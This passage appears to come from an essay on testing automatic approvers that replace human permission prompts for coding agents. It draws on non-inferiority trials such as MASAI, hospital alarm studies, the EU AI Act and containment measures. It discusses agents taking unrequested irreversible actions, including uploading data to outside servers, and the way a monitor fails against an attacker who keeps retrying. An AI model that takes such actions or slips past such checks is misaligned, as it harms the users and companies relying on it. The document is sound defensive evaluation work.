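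The Texas study is probably the best guide to the size of the effect, because it measured accidents in normal driving, so its results include the effect of any change in how people drove. Driver-assistance systems reduced accidents by 11% to 14%, with no significant change in distance driven. Two of the study's three authors had written the 2006 paper on airbags, so they weren't predisposed to dismiss risk compensation. Risk compensation seems to occur in some settings, but it doesn't usually cancel the benefit.

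Programmers have more room to increase their exposure than drivers do. A driver with better brakes can still drive only one car, while a programmer who stops answering prompts can run several agents at once and leave some working overnight. Anthropic promotes auto mode partly for this additional work, as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks.

Users might also give a trusted agent vaguer instructions or access to more systems. In the autonomy study, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The lower figure could reflect misplaced confidence, but Anthropic points out that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Kunsman returned to manual checks for production work, which is the opposite of risk compensation.

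Anthropic could test this by comparing how the number of actions per user changed on each plan around August 14, 2026, when auto mode became the default for new sessions on some plans while companies on the Enterprise plan still had to opt in. Maheshri and colleagues used a similar difference in timing, comparing versions of the same car model that got driver assistance in different years. The comparison should include people who kept their old setting, because those who choose auto mode may differ from those who don't. It should also count irreversible actions and the systems that users let the agent reach, since use might become riskier without changing the number of actions.

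## Setting the pass mark and rechecking it

A team should write down what counts as success before it sees any results. If permission prompts fall by 95%, the team will be reluctant to call the change a failure, even when harm has increased. Medical researchers have the same problem when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the standard one. They use a non-inferiority test, which checks that the new treatment isn't worse than the standard one by more than an amount fixed in advance.

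For an automatic approver, the steps would be:

1. Choose a measure of harm as the main outcome, such as serious harmful actions per programmer per month.
2. Choose what to compare the approver with, usually people's current habits, and fix the non-inferiority margin, which is the largest worsening the team would accept.
3. Measure harm under both arrangements, divide the new rate by the old one, and calculate a 95% confidence interval for this ratio.
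4. Pass the approver only if the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of 20%, the upper end has to be below 1.20.
5. Count the saved work as a benefit only if the approver has passed.

The fourth step is much stricter than a finding of "no significant difference", which almost any small study will produce. Suppose a team finds 5 harmful actions with the approver and 4 without it, over the same amount of work. The difference is far from significant, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.34 to 4.7, so there could be more than four times as much harm with the approver as there would be without it.

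An approver that passes may still be slightly worse than what it replaces. The team accepts that risk to save work, so the margin should depend on how much the saved work is worth and who would suffer the additional harm.

### Margin, harm rate and sample size

The margin determines how much harm has to occur before the test can give an answer. If the approver is exactly as safe as the old arrangement, and the team wants an 80% chance of passing it, the standard approximation is:

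harmful actions needed in each group ≈ 15.7 / (ln(1 + margin))²

Dividing the result by the share of actions that end in harm gives the number of actions.

| Margin | Harmful actions needed in each group | Actions per group if 1 in 1,000 does harm | Actions per group if 1 in 100,000 does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 472 | 472,000 | 47 million |
| 50% | 95 | 95,000 | 9.5 million |
| 100% (harm doubles) | 33 | 33,000 | 3.3 million |

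Someone also has to find the harmful actions among all the others. A team with only about 30 harmful actions in each group can rule out a doubling of harm but not a much smaller increase, and it should report that margin instead of claiming the approver is "as safe". The team needs less evidence if the approver is safer than people. If it lets through 20% less harm than they do, about 100 harmful actions in each group are enough for a 20% margin.

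Every item in a seeded test is harmful, so a few hundred items give a usable catch rate even when real harm is rare. But seeded tests can't measure how much harm an agent does in ordinary work, so a sensible rule also uses evidence from that work.

### MASAI, a trial that put missed cancers first

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram (a breast X-ray). The MASAI trial tested whether software could reduce this work safely. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (*Lancet*, 2026).

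The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, commercial software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

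The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these cancers are new, but radiologists missed others at screening. They are usually found because a woman falls ill or notices a lump, so the count doesn't depend on the software or the radiologists recognising their own mistakes. Few measures of missed harm from coding agents are independent in this way.

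The figures for workload and for cancers found at screening come from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Sensitivity (the catch rate) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
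| Specificity (one minus the false-alarm rate) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | |

The ratio of the interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. AI-supported reading narrowly passed, because the upper end of that range was below 1.20, the limit set by the 20% margin. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Two or three more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end past the limit.

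By the approximation used for the table of margins, a trial with this many interval cancers would have had only about a 23% chance of passing if the two methods were equally good. AI-supported reading passed because it did better than standard reading in the trial, whether through a real advantage, chance or both. AusDoc's headline, that AI "cuts interval cancers by 12%", is too strong, because the confidence interval includes no difference and extends to an 18% increase.

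It also helps to express the margin as a number of people. A 20% increase on 1.76 per 1,000 would be about 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. Statistics can't show whether a 44% cut in reading is worth that risk. Sweden has a shortage of breast radiologists, according to Lund University, so keeping the current amount of reading might sometimes mean less screening.

The rise in sensitivity is good news, but it may overstate the benefit to patients. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused trouble, and finding a harmless cancer raises sensitivity without helping the patient. The expert panel sees a sign of real benefit in the fact that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and hadn't reached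 the lymph nodes. Data on breast cancer deaths would be stronger evidence, but they take many more years to collect.

MASAI took place in one country's public screening programme and used double reading as the comparison. Its result may not apply where one radiologist reads each mammogram. It also tested the sorting and the marking together, so it can't show whether sorting alone would have been safe.

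The researchers checked for harm before they had the interval cancer results. Sánchez describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. A sharp fall in detection would have shown up then. A team testing an approver can use seeded tests in the first weeks to check for a similar fall, while evidence about harm in real use builds up.

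### Hospital alarms, where most studies counted the alarms

Hospital bedside monitors sound an alarm when a measurement such as heart rate or blood oxygen leaves a set range. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (Paine, Goel and colleagues, 2016) found that the share of alarms needing any action ranged from less than 1% to 36% across studies. It also reviewed eight studies of ways to reduce alarms. Five measured safety, and the other three reported only alarm figures, such as a 43% fall on one unit.

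One of the five shows why the missing measurements matter. Researchers randomly assigned recovery-room patients to monitors that sounded when blood oxygen fell below 90%, the usual limit, or below 85%. The lower limit produced 61% fewer alarms, so a hospital that counted only alarms would have adopted it. But 6% of the patients monitored at that limit had truly low blood oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% at the usual limit.

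Other changes looked safer. One cardiac unit had 89% fewer audible alarms with no increase in adverse events. A children's ward went from 180 alarms per patient per day to 40 and reported no missed cases of sudden deterioration. But both were comparisons over time at a single hospital. A ward may also have so few cases of sudden deterioration that missing none could be luck.

Safety reporting hasn't improved much in newer studies. Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão (2026), in *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, reviewed nine studies of intensive care and similar units, five of which tested a change. Their summary of the findings gives a patient safety result for only one of the five, a study in a children's unit that reported 43% fewer unnecessary alarms without compromising safety. Across the two reviews, about 6 of 13 studies that tried to improve alarms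 reported anything about safety.

Ferreira and colleagues warn that a change in the number of alarms isn't the same as a change in safety. In one of their studies, the number rose after nurses adjusted the alarm limits to individual patients. The new limits may have been worse, or they may have caught more real problems, and we can't tell which from the count. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, also concluded that the safety effects of alarm management remain uncertain.

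### A written rule for an automatic approver

A rule for an approver can follow MASAI's order, with harm first and work second. In an invented example, a company whose 200 programmers use a coding agent writes the rule before the trial begins.

| Part of the rule | What the company wrote beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | For two months, 100 randomly chosen programmers use the approver and 100 keep their current settings | Done |
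| Main harm measure | Unrequested actions that take more than an hour to repair or can't be repaired, per programmer per month | 0.52 with the approver, 0.50 without |
| Margin | The upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio is below 1.5 | 1.37 (pass) |
| Irreversible actions | Of 200 harmful test actions, the approver and sandbox together let through at most 12 | 21 (fail) |
| Useful work | Programmers finish at least 95% as many tasks | 108% (pass) |
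| Load, a benefit only if everything above passes | Minutes a day spent on prompts, interruptions and final review | 22, down from 50 |
| Reversal after launch | The old settings return if there are 125 serious harms in a month, or one that takes over 100 hours to repair | Not yet needed |

The company counts harm per programmer rather than per action, so if people give the agent more work, any additional harm counts against the approver. A model looks for possible harm in every session, and a person confirms each case without knowing which group the session came from.

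The company chose the margin by comparing added repair time with saved oversight time. Without the approver, 100 programmers would suffer about 50 serious harms a month. Each takes an average of four hours to repair, or 200 hours in total, so a 50% increase would add 100 hours. The company expected the approver to save at least 500 hours of oversight a month. This comparison works only because the people who save the time also do the repairs. If customers bore the harm, the company would need a much smaller margin.

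Over the two months there were 104 serious harms with the approver and 100 without, a ratio of 1.04 with an interval from 0.79 to 1.37. With a 20% margin, the approver would have failed on the same data. The company would have had to run the trial for more than nine months to have a good chance of passing an approver that was as safe as having none. The true uncertainty is larger if a few careless users caused many of the harms.

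Irreversible actions have their own minimum because a few of them can go unnoticed in a total made up mostly of repairable damage. The limit of 12 in 200 is based on how often a bad approver would pass. One that lets through 10% of such actions would pass about 3% of the time, and one that lets through 5% would pass about 80% of the time.

The approver failed with 21 misses, although it had cut the oversight work by more than half. The company read the 21 cases and found that 15 were uploads to outside servers. It then blocked all outgoing connections except to a short list of sites and ran the test again with 200 new items, of which 8 got through.

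The company had decided in advance to allow itself one retest, which raises a bad approver's chance of passing from 3% to about 6%. It used new items for the retest because it had just changed its settings to stop 15 of the old ones.

After launch, all 200 programmers use the approver, and the company should expect about 104 serious harms a month. At the margin, there would be 150. If the company keeps looking for harm in the same way, a trigger of 125 would catch a rise to 150 in about 98% of months and go off by chance in about 2% of months when the rate hasn't risen. The other trigger is a single very costly harm. It gives the company time to find out whether the same thing could happen again, but it can't show that the rate has changed.

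### Checking again after launch

The result of a trial applies to one approver, one agent and one kind of work, and vendors may update a model many times a year. Repeating a two-month trial for every update would be impractical, so the rule should match the check to the change:

- If the approver's model or instructions change, the team repeats the seeded test and measures false blocks too, since a new model can appear to miss less by refusing to answer.
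- If the agent's model changes, the team labels a sample of the actions it proposes before any check has acted, because the new agent may attempt different kinds of harm.
- If the agent gets new tasks or access to new systems, the team writes test items for them. An approver that recognises a dangerous deletion may know nothing about payments.
- If nothing changes that the team knows of, it still repeats the seeded test every few months, since vendors can update a hosted model without much notice and users' habits drift.

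Each new version needs to be compared with the original arrangement as well as with the previous version. If each version is allowed to cause up to 20% more harm than the last, four successive versions could all pass and together roughly double the harm (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07).

The approver becomes harder to compare with the original arrangement once nobody uses the old settings. A company could keep a few randomly chosen programmers on them, so that it doesn't credit the approver with improvements in the agent. With ten programmers, the comparison would be slow and depend heavily on those people's habits. The old settings might also expose them to more harm if the approver is better.

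Someone outside the product team should keep the test items and replace any that the team or the vendor has seen.

The same person needs access to the raw records, including the settings, the approver's decisions and the cases the company decided not to count as harm. A summary written by the team that promised fewer prompts isn't enough. These records contain source code and passwords, so an outside inspector may have to work inside the company's systems. The rule is easier to share. A company could give its customers or auditor a dated copy before the test starts, just as Gommers and colleagues had a trial protocol and a public registry entry to work from.

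### What European law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires providers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. As appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and how people use it.

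The article requires that effective oversight be possible, but it sets no catch rate and describes no test of whether overseers catch mistakes. *Automation bias in the AI Act* is sceptical of the article's duty to make people aware of their own automation bias. It examines how hard the duty would be to enforce, and argues that the law's focus on providers neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A warning label about over-reliance would do little to help a reviewer who is on the three-hundredth prompt of the day.

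These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a European trade association, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those inside products. The stand-alone group includes AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary coding agent probably wouldn't be in this group, but an agent that assesses loan applications could well be. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk, so adding a human approver wouldn't take the loan agent out of the group.

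Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, comes closer to asking for evidence. Its guide (AESIA, 2025) recommends a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether its overseers notice. In one example, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to spot it and enter the right one. The organisation using the system would run this test before release and as training. The guide also calls for special attention to training and procedures whenever the data or the model changes.

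The guide isn't legally binding, and it doesn't specify what share of the errors overseers must catch. It also restricts forced errors to test environments, because a false dose in real use could reach a patient. This restriction is sensible for insulin, but a company can safely insert false permission prompts into real work, as airports do with test images.

For high-risk systems, AESIA also usually recommends that a person validate each action. It advises against relying on reversing actions afterwards, since some effects on people's rights are hard to undo. A company that used an automatic approver for such a system would have trouble following this advice, however good its test results were.

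### When a single miss could be a disaster

The most serious objection to this kind of acceptance rule is that it can't test for the worst harm. In MASAI, a missed cancer is terrible for one woman but can't harm the other 100,000. An agent, however, could wipe out a company's data with one action, so the average harm in a trial may be a poor measure of the risk that matters most.

Even if a trial covered a million actions without a disaster, the 3/n bound would still allow a rate of up to three disasters per million actions. At $50 million per disaster, that rate would mean an expected loss of $150 per action, far more than the saved prompts are worth.

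Seeded tests cover only the kinds of disaster that someone has thought of. A high catch rate also offers limited protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If an approver stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one through.

For harm of this kind, the case for safety has to rest on what the agent can do. An agent without the password to the production database can't delete it, whether or not the approver is paying attention to the right thing. Someone can check this in one attempt, instead of a million, by logging in with the agent's credentials and trying to delete a dummy record.

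The company in the example could list everything its agent can reach and write down the worst thing it could do with each item before a person could stop it. Wherever the loss would be unacceptable, the company removes the access or limits it:

- Backups go to a separate account that the agent can't open.
- Database access is read-only unless a task needs more.
- A spending cap applies to anything the agent can buy or rent.
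- Bulk deletions stop after a fixed number of files until a person confirms.

Containment can also fail. Claude Code's sandbox may not start, and files have leaked through a website that an administrator had approved. The company should therefore check these limits separately after every settings change, and it shouldn't count two of them as independent if the same mistake would disable both.

Some jobs also need dangerous access. An agent can't move a live database to a new server without being able to damage it. The company can have the agent rehearse on a copy, limit its access to an hour, and have two people confirm the final step. If the company couldn't survive the worst case even with these precautions, a good score on the acceptance test doesn't justify giving the agent the job.
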